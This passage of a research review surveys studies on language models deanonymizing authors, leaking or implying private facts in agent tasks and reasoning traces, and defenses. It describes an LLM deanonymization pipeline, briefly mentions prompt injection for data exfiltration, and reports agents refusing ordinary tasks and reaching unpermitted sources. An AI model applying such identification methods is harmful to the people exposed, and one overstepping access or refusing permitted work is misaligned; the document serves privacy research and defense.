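Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models can automatically identify anonymous people from what they write. The team could not check a model's guesses about truly anonymous accounts, and naming the owners would cause the harm being studied, so it built test cases in two ways. It took accounts that people had openly linked to their real names and removed the names, handles and personal web addresses. It also split single accounts into two profiles to see whether a model could match the halves.

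In one experiment, an AI agent received a summary of someone's posts and searched the open web to identify the author. The targets included 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and declined to guess for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The agent named 13 of 25 academics on Reddit, but only 9 of 36 people from a career forum, who mostly discussed generic software topics.

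For larger tests, the team used a fixed sequence of steps. A model summarizes what each person's posts reveal, and a search finds the profiles with the most similar summaries. A model then compares the leading candidates and picks one or abstains. The system ranks or scores its matches by confidence, so an attacker can keep only the most confident ones.

Precision is the share of guesses that are right, and recall is the share of matchable people the attack matches correctly. A more cautious attacker gets higher precision but lower recall. The table compares the attack's recall at 99% precision with that of an adapted version of the Netflix method.

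| Test by Lermen and colleagues | Candidates | Netflix-style method | With language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match Reddit users across film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match Reddit users' older and newer posts | 10,000 | close to 0% | about a third |

The comparison step accounts for most of the gain in the LinkedIn test, where search alone reached 4.4%. Another passage in the paper gives a different top figure, 33.0%, for what appears to be the same test. Both figures are far above the older method's.

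The film test was hard because the models saw only opinions about films, and nearly half the users had mentioned just one film in both places. People who write more are much easier to match. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users with one film in common and 48.1% for users with ten or more.

### Bigger crowds and missing matches

A larger anonymity set protects people less than one might hope. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to these results, where N is the number of candidates:

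recall (%) ≈ 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates lowers the attacker's success rate by about nine percentage points. Extending this trend to 100 million candidates gives a success rate of 27%, but that is far more candidates than the team tested.

In these tests every person had a match somewhere in the pool. A real attacker often can't know that, and people without a match give the attack more chances to accuse somebody wrongly. If π is the share of people who have a match, then

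precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

R is recall, W is how often the attack picks the wrong candidate for someone who has a match, and F is how often it makes a guess about someone who has no match. When π is small, the result depends almost entirely on F.

The study reports that recall stays around 9% at 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 has a match. This is its most striking result but also one of its weakest, because the team had only 5,000 people without a match to test on. At that recall, 90% precision requires a false-alarm rate of about one in a million or lower, and a single false alarm among the 5,000 would have cut precision to about 4%. The result must therefore come from a confidence level that happened to produce no false alarms, and the sample is too small to show that the true rate is low enough.

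### How well the results carry over

In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their targets were probably easier to identify than average. People who link their accounts to their real names may not care much about anonymity, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than a person's official and secret accounts would. A reader of the paper made a similar point and asked for tests on people who are trying to hide.

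The team replies that recall may be overestimated but the rate of wrong guesses should carry over, because a well-calibrated attacker would abstain on harder cases. That depends on the model staying well calibrated. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) found that removing web search made DeepSeek-V4 Flash badly overconfident, and the precision of its most confident guesses fell from 99% to 55%. Two other models became more hesitant and remained accurate.

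The most realistic evidence comes from redacted interviews about AI that Anthropic published. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 of 125 scientists who had discussed their past research. They didn't have the participants' true identities, so they checked the matches by hand, and judged that the agent had correctly named 9. Wen and Li examined all 1,250 interviews, most of them with people who weren't scientists, and found 43 matches (3.4%) that were consistent across repeated runs. They used a fairly small model, so a stronger one might find more, but most participants stayed anonymous.

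Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had hosted public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, so that the models' guesses could be checked. The best models correctly named 47% to 48% of these people. Across all the models, on average, 51% of professors were identified confidently and correctly but only 6% of actors, probably because a professor's employer and publications are easy to look up together, while an actor shares credits with a large cast. The main obstacle was finding the right page. No model retrieved the person's name in more than 53.3% of cases, but a model that retrieved the name usually identified the person. Everyone in the sample had a public presence online, so these rates don't apply to the general population.

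In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reused the Netflix data and gave agents only two slightly inaccurate ratings per person. GPT-5 picked the right record out of 1,000 in 79.2% of cases, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the classical method. Claude 4.5 did so in 53.3% of cases, so only GPT-5 outperformed the classical method.

They also used search histories that AOL released in 2006 with the names removed. An agent searched for identities in 40 histories chosen for their recurring places, jobs and interests, and named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public sources.

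### Naming a writer without searching

The newest models can sometimes name an author without searching. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models who wrote a single text, without giving them web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public. The model also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. A username leads to everything else the person has posted under it, even though it isn't a legal name.

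This method works only for writers the model learned about in training. Claude Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 92% of stories by people it rated as very familiar, but under 2% of texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. So someone who has published little is fairly safe from this method, though not from an agent that can search for their employer and hobbies. For prolific writers, deleting old posts doesn't help against models already trained on them.

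### Why misuse is hard to block

Lermen and colleagues doubt that safeguards in the model can stop such attacks. Each step looks ordinary, because people have many harmless reasons to summarize text, search for similar profiles and rank candidates. A company that sees one request at a time may find no reason to refuse it, and nobody monitors open models that run on an attacker's own computer. They suggest that websites limit bulk access to users' posts, which would at least make the attacks harder.

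A model can sometimes name an anonymous person during a harmless task, when there is no misuse to detect. In a test by Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5 was asked to analyze two datasets and named the right individual in 16 of 20 cases. Instructing it to protect privacy reduced this but also made its analysis worse.

Changing the text before publication helps more, though the usual method is weak. Wen and Li tested several defenses on 143 of their interviews, each of which at least one model could originally identify.

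| Defense, as tested by Wen and Li | Average share of interviews identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar terms | 62.0% |
| Masking and paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that resemble those used in earlier attacks | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Telling the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

The strongest attacker still named 85.3% of the people after masking, because the remaining phrases could identify them. A job described alongside a project and a period of time can be enough to find someone. False details protected people better than masking did, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still gave the right name.

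The instruction in the last row did best on average, but an attacker would leave it out. It also hides part of the problem, because in 37% of the cases where a model gave no name, the name had already appeared in its search results. LINDDUN's current definition of identifying is about learning who someone is, so under it the threat may have occurred even when the final answer gives no name.

### What identifiability covers

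The same definition correctly describes the harm to the forum writer, so LINDDUN needs no new category for it. But analysts need to revise their estimate of how likely the threat is. In 2011, an analyst could reasonably have ranked pseudonymous posts as low risk, because few people would pay an investigator to spend hours on a stranger. That reasoning is much weaker when an attempt costs a few dollars.

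The analyst should now examine what Pfitzmann and Hansen call the robustness of anonymity, which is how well it holds up when circumstances change, such as when a stronger attacker appears. Published text stays available while models improve. The conference reviews from 2020, for example, were written years before any model could name their authors. Lermen and colleagues suggest testing whether AI agents can identify people in a dataset before releasing it. This seems better than labeling all pseudonymous text either safe or unsafe, since the risk is very different for a professor than for someone with hardly any presence online. Estimating that risk also matters in law, where whether data counts as identifiable depends partly on the effort needed to identify someone.

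Unlike the forum writer, who shared a sensitive fact without giving a name, Ana gave her name but never said whether she was pregnant. Her anonymity set already has only one member, so a guess about pregnancy can't make it smaller.

Identifying a person can also expose sensitive facts about them. Ko and colleagues point out that once an AOL search history has a name attached, its searches about illness, debt or a family crisis become part of that person's record. Similarly, naming the forum writer would expose the relapse without anyone having to infer it. But an analyst who checks Ana's assistant only for identification would miss the threat in its guess that she is pregnant.

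## Disclosure when the software decides what to tell whom

In the 2011 version of LINDDUN, disclosure meant a leak to someone with no authority to see the data, such as a hospital clerk who opens a neighbor's file or a thief who copies the database. The usual defense is access control, in which an administrator decides in advance who may read what and the software refuses everyone else.

No such rule stops Ana's assistant from telling her manager too much. Ana gave the assistant access to her mail and calendar and asked it to write to him. Access control can keep the manager out of Ana's mailbox, but it can't determine which facts from the mailbox belong in the message, so the assistant decides that as it writes.

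LINDDUN's current wording includes excessive sharing, so it covers a message that contains too much information, but an analyst still has to decide how much is excessive.

### Contextual integrity and Ana's message

One way to decide what software should disclose, and to whom, is to apply Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of conversations between agents, gives the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a doctor but wouldn't expect to reach a bank's loan officer.

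*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lists the five parameters that describe a flow in this theory: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information moves, such as in confidence or for sale). Changing any of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

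People who delegate a task to an agent usually expect it to pass on only what the task requires (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026, *SPILLage*). The table applies this transmission principle to three messages that Ana's assistant might write. The sender is always the assistant on Ana's behalf, the recipient is her manager and the subject is Ana, so only the other two parameters vary.

| Message | Type of information | Transmission principle | Verdict |
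|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana is pregnant and would rather not fly." | A health condition, which the assistant has only guessed | Broken, since moving a trip doesn't require it | Violation |
| "Ana has a clinic visit that week." | A medical appointment | Doubtful, since Ana shared the appointment so that the assistant could move a meeting | Depends on the workplace |
| "Ana can't travel that week. Could we look at other dates?" | Her availability | Kept, since the manager needs this to rebook | Appropriate |

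The first message is a direct disclosure, which means it explicitly states a protected fact. The clinic message is harder to judge because it doesn't mention pregnancy, but a manager who has also noticed Ana drinking juice at a work dinner might deduce that she is pregnant. If he does, the message has caused inferential leakage, which means giving a recipient clues that let them deduce an unstated fact. None of the five parameters covers what a recipient might deduce, so the analyst has to remember to treat the deduction as another type of information.

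It also isn't obvious whose norms the assistant should follow. In some offices people explain every absence, so a request without a reason could look evasive, while in others giving a reason would seem odd. Ana's own wishes may differ from both. She might have already told her manager the reason over lunch, or she might be keeping it quiet until a promotion goes through, and her mailbox may not show either.

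People who design tests of disclosure have the same problem, and they tend to score only the clearest cases. For *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 label which facts about an invented person belong in which messages. The model answered in three roles taken from Alan Westin's privacy surveys: someone who distrusts organizations, someone who weighs benefits against drawbacks, and someone who isn't concerned. A fact counted only if all three roles agreed. Each invented person had about 147 facts, and for an average message the roles agreed that about 7 were necessary and 84 were inappropriate, which left more than a third unscored. Those are probably the facts real people would argue about. Three roles played by one model may also agree more readily than three people would.

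### Early tests on meeting notes

In 2023 Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues published ConfAIde, a set of tests based on contextual integrity. In the most realistic test, three people in a meeting discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and agree that the colleague must not find out. The colleague then joins the meeting, and afterwards a model writes a summary for everyone who attended, with instructions to preserve privacy. GPT-4 included the secret in 39% of its summaries and ChatGPT in 57%. When each model summarized each of the 20 meetings ten times, GPT-4 revealed the secret at least once for 80% of the meetings and ChatGPT for 85%.

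Mireshghallah and colleagues describe these as situations in which people would not reveal the information. They asked crowd workers about 270 simpler stories, in which a character has to decide whether to pass on someone else's secret, but they didn't ask anyone about the meetings. In just nine of the stories, most workers preferred the reply that revealed the secret.

GPT-4 revealed the secret at least once in ten attempts in 22% of the same stories, and ChatGPT did so in 93%. Yet when the researchers asked directly whether sharing the secret was acceptable, GPT-4 wrongly approved in only 6% of the stories and ChatGPT in only 4%. ChatGPT could evidently answer a question about privacy correctly and then write a reply that contradicted its answer. Both models are long out of date, so the figures don't describe current systems, but later researchers studied the difference between answering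 questions about privacy and behaving accordingly.

### Agents with tasks and memories

Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025), in *AgentDAM*, gave agents 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and GitLab, where programmers collaborate on code. Each task came with a chat or an email thread that mixed relevant facts with private ones the task didn't need. One task was to comment on a proposed code change, and the thread also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. Agents running on three versions of GPT-4 leaked unneeded private facts in 25% to 46% of tasks. In the main comparison, agents running on Llama and Claude models did so in 10% to 12%.

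Agents leaked most in tasks that called for a lot of writing. At least one model leaked information in 89 of the 96 tasks that required writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 tasks that involved adding a product to a wish list.

*AgentDAM* also concludes that asking a model about privacy makes it look more careful than it is. The comparison behind this seems to contain an error, because the scores listed for privacy in action are identical to the agents' task-completion scores. The privacy scores elsewhere in the paper only partly support the conclusion. GPT-4o scored 91.5% when asked and 63.8% when acting, but GPT-4 Turbo scored almost the same on both, and two Llama models scored higher when acting.

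CIMemories tests assistants with long memories by giving a model everything stored about an invented person and having it write a message for a given purpose, such as applying for a loan. Mireshghallah and colleagues count a fact as leaked if, in five attempts, it appears in even one message where it doesn't belong. GPT-5 leaked 25% of the facts that it should at least sometimes have withheld, and Alibaba's Qwen-3 32B leaked 69%. GPT-4o leaked the least, at 15%, but it included only 44% of the facts that recipients needed, compared with 57% for GPT-5.

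Some leaks were glaring. One message to a landlord mentioned a suspended nursing license, and another to an emergency room included the amount of a withheld bonus. More often, a model kept to the right subject but gave too many details. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the financial facts the office needed and 14% of those it didn't.

A measure that counts any slip in any attempt rises with use. If p is the chance that one message leaks a given fact, and the messages are independent, then

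chance of at least one leak in n messages = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message has a 1% chance of leaking a fact, the chance of at least one leak reaches 33% after 40 messages. The CIMemories percentages are cumulative in this way, so they are higher than the chance of a leak in any one message, but a cumulative measure suits disclosures because nobody can take them back. With one attempt per task, the share of facts that GPT-5 had leaked rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40.

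*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) uses a benchmark other than CIMemories, partly because many labels are missing from the published CIMemories data, which makes results hard to reproduce.

*AgentCIScope* (2026) tested 12 agents and found that they protected explicit identifiers, such as credit card numbers, far better than personal preferences and other contextual information. *PiSAs* (2026) tested agents that serve several users and found that private details were much harder to keep out when they looked relevant to the task than when they were plainly unrelated. Ana's clinic visit looks relevant to a message about when she can travel, so it is the kind of detail that agents tend to disclose.

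However, CIMemories would miss the resulting harm. Its scoring model counts a fact as revealed only if the message states all of it, and is instructed to ignore anything merely implied. A message that mentioned the clinic and led Ana's manager to guess that she was pregnant would count as leaking at most the appointment, not the pregnancy.

### InferPriv and the clues in a reply

In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measure this kind of leakage. They invented 10 people, each with 27 unremarkable memories, such as shopping receipts and calendar reminders. They then added three records that point to one of ten sensitive attributes: type 1 diabetes, hypertension, pregnancy, insomnia, irritable bowel syndrome, gout, Judaism, Islam, financial distress or low income. The assistant then answered one of ten routine requests about lodging, transportation, meals or a work schedule. Removing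 implausible combinations, such as a pregnant man, left 950 test cases.

In one case, a coordinator invites Paula to a conference in Chicago and asks whether the hotel should know about any special needs. Paula's memory includes a tax record and a doctor's note that mention her diabetes. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol wrote a reply that included a Friday meeting and a vegetarian breakfast and asked for a refrigerator suitable for insulin, but didn't use the word "diabetes". Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, played the recipient and read only the reply, and its first guess was that the sender had diabetes.

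The researchers checked that the guess came from the diabetes records by removing them and running the same request again. In those five replies, nothing led the recipient to guess diabetes. The benchmark makes this comparison for every case:

inferential leakage = average of (H with the sensitive records − H without them)

H is 1 if the recipient guesses the attribute from at least one of five replies, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the second term removes lucky guesses and guesses based on the person's other memories. Direct disclosure is the share of cases in which at least one of the five replies contains a word listed for that attribute, such as "diabetic" or "T1D". The test excludes requests that the assistant could answer properly only by acting on the sensitive records.

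Huang and colleagues tested five models with two prompts. One asked for a personalized reply, and the other added an instruction not to overshare sensitive information. The table gives the share of cases with a leak, based on the recipient's first guess.

| Model | Stated, ordinary prompt | Inferred, ordinary prompt | Stated, privacy-aware prompt | Inferred, privacy-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
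| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

Across the ten results (five models with two prompts each), inferential leakage exceeded direct disclosure by an average of 16.8 percentage points. The privacy-aware prompt reduced both, but the gap between them stayed about the same, at roughly 16 points without it and 17 with it. GPT-6.1-Sol would have received a perfect score if the test had measured only direct disclosure.

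More reasoning didn't prevent indirect disclosure. With the privacy-aware prompt, GPT-6.1-Sol disclosed nothing directly at low, medium or high reasoning effort, but the recipient still guessed the attribute in 25%, 21% and 24% of cases respectively. With three guesses instead of one, the recipient succeeded in 25% to 29% of cases.

Deleting the names of conditions from memory didn't help either. When Huang and colleagues removed words such as "type 1 diabetes" from the records but kept the list of supplies, leakage with the privacy-aware prompt was 20.6%, almost the same as before. Leakage was also higher with records than with a plain statement that the person had the condition (21.0% against 14.0%), perhaps because a list of supplies suggests more things to ask a hotel for.

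Typical clues to pregnancy included requests for fully cooked food, non-alcoholic drinks, an aisle seat and easy access to a restroom. Ana's assistant could easily make any of these requests while arranging a trip, and each would seem considerate.

The benchmark's word lists make the gap look somewhat larger than it is. A reply that mentions insulin counts only as a clue to diabetes, and one that mentions "keep kosher" only as a clue to Judaism, although most readers would regard either as close to a statement. Longer lists would move some cases from inferential leakage to direct disclosure, but the total wouldn't fall, because the recipient would still make the same guesses.

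The definition of a necessary fact is also narrow. Paula may need to keep her insulin cold, but the benchmark treats the refrigerator as unnecessary because no memory records it as a requirement. Huang and colleagues reply that the assistant could have asked whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medication. This seems right for Paula, but it would be harder to request a low-sodium dinner without hinting at a health condition.

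The 21% counts every case in which at least one of five replies leaked, so the rate for a single reply could be lower. The formula for repeated messages gives a rough range, from about 5% if every case is equally risky to 21% if the same cases leak every time. The recipient was also a model instructed to look for private attributes. A hotel clerk with forty bookings to process would probably make fewer guesses, and a manager who knows Ana might make better ones.

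LINDDUN's data disclosure type can cover these leaks, because the mention of insulin is itself personal data that the coordinator didn't need. To find them, an analyst has to consider both what a message contains and what a reader could infer from it.

### What an agent's choices reveal

A recipient can also learn something from the form of a message. Suppose Ana's assistant normally gives a reason when it moves a meeting, such as a dentist's appointment or a late train, but leaves the reason out whenever it involves something sensitive. The manager would soon notice that a missing reason means something. *Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows* (2026) calls this selection-channel leakage, and points out that it can occur even when every possible message is harmless by itself. It measures the leak as the improvement in an observer's guesses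 after seeing the messages:

gain = accuracy with the messages − accuracy without them

By this standard, the third version of Ana's message is safe only if the assistant would also leave out the reason on ordinary occasions.

Agents that use websites also reveal personal information through what they click. Roh and colleagues had agents shop on Amazon and eBay for invented people whose messages included irrelevant personal facts. In their running example, a divorced person wants glucose test strips. An agent might type "for recently divorced women" into the search box, which states the fact, or "for single mom", which implies it. It could also click a filter for divorce party supplies or scroll through products for single mothers, and the shop can record all of these actions.

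Across 1,080 runs, every combination of agent software and model overshared. The paper's headline result, that actions revealed five times as much as typed text, comes from GPT-4o with one agent program on Amazon. Roh and colleagues counted 905 actions there that referred directly to an irrelevant fact, and 182 pieces of text that did. On eBay, the same model and program leaked more through text (58 instances against 28). Implied facts also came mostly from text on Amazon, and including them reduces the ratio there to about two to one. Some of the facts counted were not sensitive, such as a preference for Bluetooth. Whatever the exact ratio, a filter on outgoing text would miss a large share of what these agents revealed.

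A secret in the prompt can affect the wording of even an apparently unrelated answer. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that an attacker who studied a model's ordinary replies could reconstruct all four digits of a secret 82% of the time, although the model refused to reveal it when asked.

### What a reasoning trace exposes

Many models produce a reasoning trace, which is working text that comes before the final answer. Ana's manager wouldn't normally see it, but the company that runs the assistant might log it, and some services show users a summary.

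In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) examined reasoning traces from models deciding whether to share items from invented profiles, such as a person's age when booking a restaurant table. They told the models to write placeholders in the trace instead of the real values. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% of traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained at least one real value.

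Green and colleagues made three models reason for six times as long. The share of answers without an inappropriate disclosure rose by about 10 percentage points on average, but the share of reasoning traces containing private data rose by about 12 points. Two of the models also became less useful because they withheld facts they should have shared.

Whether private data in a trace violates anyone's privacy depends on who receives it. If the text stays on Ana's phone and then disappears, it's hard to see a violation. But traces do not always stay private. In one of Green and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 declined to give a user's age, then continued reasoning in its answer and stated that the user was 41. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a password in its answers to people who weren't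 entitled to it. But the password often appeared in the summaries of its reasoning that Google's service supplied to developers.

A trace can also contain a conclusion that the answer leaves out. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested agents on information that becomes sensitive when a model combines it. Turning on reasoning cut the leak rate in final answers from 89% to 81%, but some traces contained sensitive conclusions that the answers did not. Ana's assistant might likewise write "she is probably pregnant, so leave out the clinic" in its trace, then write a discreet message to her manager. Her manager would not see the inference, but the log would still contain health information that she never provided.

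### Assistants that draw people out

Sometimes the disclosure runs in the other direction, from the user to whoever operates the assistant. The chatbot that Staab and colleagues instructed to draw out personal details in friendly conversation is an extreme case. The users supplied all the information themselves, so no access rule was broken and a filter on the chatbot's outgoing messages would have found nothing wrong. Under contextual integrity, the fault is that the users, who are both senders and subjects, share details on the false understanding that they're having a chat.

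Ordinary assistants may have a milder version of the same effect. Mireshghallah and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, suggest that people may tell an AI model things they would hesitate to tell another person, because they believe the conversation will remain secure. Product design can take advantage of that belief. According to *Position*, OpenAI and Anthropic both had policies in September 2025 that let them train on a conversation if the user clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, even if the user had opted out of training. Most people presumably see that click as a comment on one answer. There is much less evidence on how often commercial assistants draw out personal details on purpose.

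Other people's software can also draw facts out of Ana's assistant. *Loyal Agents* (2026) considers a recipient whose interests conflict with the user's and who probes for information to use against the user. A landlord's agent might ask why Ana needs a larger apartment so soon, and a friendly, complete answer would weaken her position. Norms offer limited guidance here because such questions are normal in a negotiation. An attacker can go further and hide instructions in a document or web page that the assistant reads, to make it send private information elsewhere.

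### Defenses and their cost in usefulness

The cheapest defense is to tell the agent to be careful. The table shows how this worked in three of the studies.

| Test of a privacy instruction | Leaks before | Leaks after | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Zharmagambetov and colleagues | 36% | 9% | 46% before, 42% after |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Zharmagambetov and colleagues | 10% | 7% | 35% before, 31% after |
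| GPT-6.1-Sol, stated facts, Huang and colleagues | 10% | 0% | 95% before, 95% after |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, inferred facts, Huang and colleagues | 36% | 21% | 95% before, 95% after |
| GPT-4o, web shopping, Roh and colleagues | 59% | 86% | not reported |

Most of the lost tasks in *AgentDAM* were ones that the agent refused for no good reason, such as commenting on a post. In *CIMemories*, stricter instructions to GPT-5 also reduced leaks but made it omit necessary facts. The instruction that backfired in web shopping was a vague warning not to use irrelevant information, and Roh and colleagues tried it on only 13 invented people. They suspect that it drew the model's attention to the irrelevant facts. The improvement in *InferPriv* seemed not to reduce task completion, but the paper's measure of completed tasks covers only needs that the memory states explicitly. Paula's reply would have received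 the same score if it had left out the refrigerator altogether.

**Giving the agent only what the task needs.** An agent can't repeat information it never received. AirGapAgent, an early system built on this idea, uses one model to select the information relevant to a task and another to carry the task out. When Roh and colleagues removed all the irrelevant facts before their agents went shopping, the share of successful tasks rose by up to 17.9 percentage points, so privacy and usefulness improved together. In that experiment, however, people had checked that every irrelevant fact was gone. Zharmagambetov and colleagues had a model do the filtering without human checks and found the results unsatisfactory.

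Ana's assistant could have access to a version of her calendar that shows only when she is busy. That would be enough to postpone a trip, and the assistant couldn't reveal the clinic in its message. A filter on her mail is much harder to build, because it has to recognize that a question about nausea is a clue to pregnancy. *InferPriv*'s result with unnamed conditions suggests that removing the obvious words would achieve little. An agent may also look elsewhere for what the filter removed. *GapLeak* (2026) found that agents lacking information they needed for a goal turned to more sensitive sources that they could reach but had no permission to use. The system therefore has to block the agent from opening those sources, because an instruction not to open them isn't enough.

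**Checks before disclosure.** A program can easily search a draft for a phone number or a diagnosis. To find clues that only imply such information, it needs something like *InferPriv*'s recipient, a second model that reads the draft and guesses what it reveals. Huang and colleagues propose that the draft could then be rewritten to keep the scheduling conflict and remove the insulin. They haven't tested this, and existing checks have a mixed record. Zharmagambetov and colleagues had a model check the agent's final output and were dissatisfied with that too. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared several filters on models' reasoning and answers and found that none worked best for every model. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) moves the check to the planning stage, before the agent has contacted anyone, which would also cover clicks and other actions that a text filter misses.

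Information-flow control instead attaches a label to data according to its source and restricts where anything derived from that data may go. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, concludes that this is the only kind of control that covers both facts pieced together from several sources and inferences across sessions. Anything derived from Ana's health questions would carry the label, so the system wouldn't have to recognize it as a clue. But a strict version could make the assistant useless. If Ana is postponing the trip because of her health, the rule would block even a message that mentions only dates.

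Developers can also train a model to judge for itself which information flows fit the norms. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small Qwen model this way and tested it on CIMemories. After 48 tasks, the model had leaked fewer than 5% of the facts it should sometimes have withheld, compared with about 26% before training and 21% with an earlier training method. CIMemories counts only stated facts, so the result doesn't show whether the model also learned to leave out clues to the others. Later training can also undo the benefit. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that training a model to be more helpful could make it bring up private memories where they didn't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

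Even good training can cover only what is generally acceptable, not whether Ana has already told her manager. Huang and colleagues suggest that when a draft could reveal something sensitive, the assistant should explain the risk and ask the user to approve the message. Ana could delete the mention of the clinic from her message about the trip in a few seconds. But if the assistant asked her about every dinner order and hotel booking, it would save her little work, and she would probably start approving drafts without reading them.

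## What people can know, deny and correct about inferences drawn on them

Asking Ana to approve each message protects her only if she can tell what the message reveals. She would notice the word "pregnant", but she might not realize what an aisle seat and fully cooked food suggest to someone who already wonders whether she is pregnant.

Three LINDDUN threat types concern a person's relation to information that others hold about them. Unawareness and unintervenability covers whether the person knows about the information and can change it, non-repudiation covers whether they can deny it, and detecting covers whether someone can learn that it exists. Of these, only unawareness and unintervenability needed new threat characteristics when Liao and colleagues extended LINDDUN to generative AI, partly because many users don't understand how these systems work.

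### Knowing what was said and what follows from it

The 2011 version of unawareness concerned users who disclosed more than they realized, so an obvious remedy was to show them what they had disclosed. That might not be enough for Ana, who could list the nausea question, the clinic visit and the juice and still not see that together they suggest pregnancy. To anticipate that inference, she would also need to know roughly how much more often pregnant women leave such clues than other women do, and the model supplies that knowledge.

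Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested how well people anticipate inferences. They showed each of 240 adults in the United States four short texts from SynthPAI, the dataset of comments by invented people. A model could infer one of eight attributes from each text, and participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of the eight. They rated the attribute a model could infer "likely" or "very likely" 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. 8% of participants spotted all four attributes, and 14% spotted none. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

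Someone who answered "very likely" to everything would have scored 100%, so Wang and colleagues also gave credit for ruling out the seven wrong attributes:

weighted score = ½ × (1 for spotting the right attribute, otherwise 0) + ½ × (wrong attributes ruled out ÷ 7)

Participants averaged 0.58. Random answers would average 0.40, but answering "very unlikely" every time would score 0.50, so 0.58 is a modest result. Participants also knew the study was about privacy, which probably made them more alert than someone asking an assistant about dinner. But the texts weren't their own, and people may judge their own words differently.

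After learning which attribute a model could infer from each text, 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four texts, and 28% were not concerned about any. Some of the 28% might have been concerned if the inferred facts had been about themselves.

### Rewriting a text to block an inference

Wang and colleagues then asked participants to rewrite each text so that a model could no longer infer the attribute. Their task was easier than Ana's because they knew what they had to hide, but only 28% of their rewrites worked. ChatGPT succeeded with 50% of the texts after one simple prompt. Rescriber, a tool that detects and replaces personal information, found something to change in 78% of the texts. It blocked the inference in 24% of those texts when it inserted placeholders and in 12% when it used more general words.

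In one text, a taxi driver mentioned driving people around. A participant changed this to giving people rides, which still hinted at the driver's job. Another text described a royal ghost in Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the model still inferred Munich. A participant hid the location better by changing the monarch to a man and the palace to a local spot known for ghost stories.

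The table shows how often different strategies worked in 124 rewrites that Wang and colleagues examined closely. Some rewrites used more than one strategy.

| Strategy | Rewrites that used it | Share that blocked the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Making the statement ambiguous | 14 | 71% |
| Replacing a detail with something more general | 24 | 67% |
| Deleting revealing words | 41 | 63% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 12 | 58% |
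| Paraphrasing | 74 | 37% |

Wang and colleagues tried to pick equal numbers of successes and failures for this sample, so the percentages probably overstate how often rewrites succeed in general. The ranking of strategies is more useful, though the differences among the top four are based on few cases. Paraphrasing, the most popular strategy, was the least effective.

Some of the failures may not be due to the rewriting. When Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", the model still guessed that the writer was married. Its output gave the reason that people of an age to have a family are often married. That guess depends more on how common marriage is than on anything left in the text.

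*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* proposes a tool called Attribution Shield, which warns users what an assistant might remember from a query and suggests safer wording. For example, it would turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the reworded queries no longer attributed the sensitive fact to the user. But a reader can still guess why someone would ask the general question. Salemi and Zamani found that paraphrased questions revealed about as much as the originals, which suggests that a model can often guess too.

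### What memory controls show

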